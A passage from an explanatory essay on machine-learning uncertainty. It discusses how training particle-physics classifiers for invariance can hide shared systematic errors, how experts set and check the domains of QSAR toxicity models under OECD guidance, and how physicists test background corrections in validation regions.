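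Suppose the classifier's output depends on two properties of fragmentation. Pythia and Herwig differ in the first, but both have the same wrong value for the second. Training that removes the classifier's dependence on the first makes its results on the two simulators agree, but leaves the error caused by the second. The same problem arises when all members of an ensemble share an error.

Ghosh and Nachman found a similar result for a continuous uncertainty. Physicists calculate many processes as a series and leave out the higher-order terms, which Haußmann and colleagues give as an example of systematic epistemic uncertainty. The truncated result depends on a scale with no physical meaning, so physicists usually halve and double that scale to estimate the size of the missing terms. Ghosh and Nachman trained a classifier to separate single top quarks from a common background while ignoring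 the scale. It was at most half as sensitive to the scale as an ordinary classifier, and its background rejection was about half as high. When they simulated the top quarks again with the next terms included, its performance changed about as much as the ordinary classifier's, or more.

These experiments show that the reported uncertainty can shrink while a known difference of the same kind remains. They don't measure the true uncertainty, because Sherpa and the more precise calculation only stand in for nature. Ghosh and Nachman accept that training for invariance can reduce real uncertainty if physicists have identified every component of it and each has a clear statistical meaning. Theory uncertainties almost never meet these conditions, and Ghosh and Nachman advise against removing them this way until physicists know the full set of parameters.

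### Checking the experts

Relying on domain knowledge could replace the model's overconfidence with that of experts. According to the OECD guidance, defining a domain by mechanism relies heavily on expert judgement, and chemicals that the body converts into something more toxic are among the hardest to exclude beforehand. Developers may also not define a domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* examined models that predict whether chemicals disrupt the thyroid hormone system and found no explicit domain for 32 of them, or about 37%.

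However, an expert's assumption is easier to criticise than one hidden in a network's weights, because other people can read it and look for cases that contradict it. For example, under the OECD's (2023) assessment framework for regulators, assessors check that the developer has described the domain in enough detail to decide whether a given substance falls inside it. If software makes that decision automatically, assessors need to be able to verify it independently. They set aside predictions outside the domain unless there is a valid reason to keep them, such as when a laboratory test is impossible and regulators still need a number.

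Developers can test a declared domain on labelled cases. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* recommends grouping test compounds by their distance from the training compounds and measuring performance in each group. Poor results in a group show where the boundary is too wide and which new experiments would be most useful. An organisation with labels from several earlier domains can also compare the limits its experts set beforehand with the errors that followed.

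Physicists can test a correction from a control region in a validation region, which lies between the control and signal regions and should also contain little signal. Suppose the corrected simulation predicts 240 events there and the experiment records 310. The difference is about 4.5 times what chance would typically produce, so the assumed ratio is wrong. Even if the counts had agreed, the ratio could still have changed between the validation region and the signal region, where the physicist has no independent count of the background.
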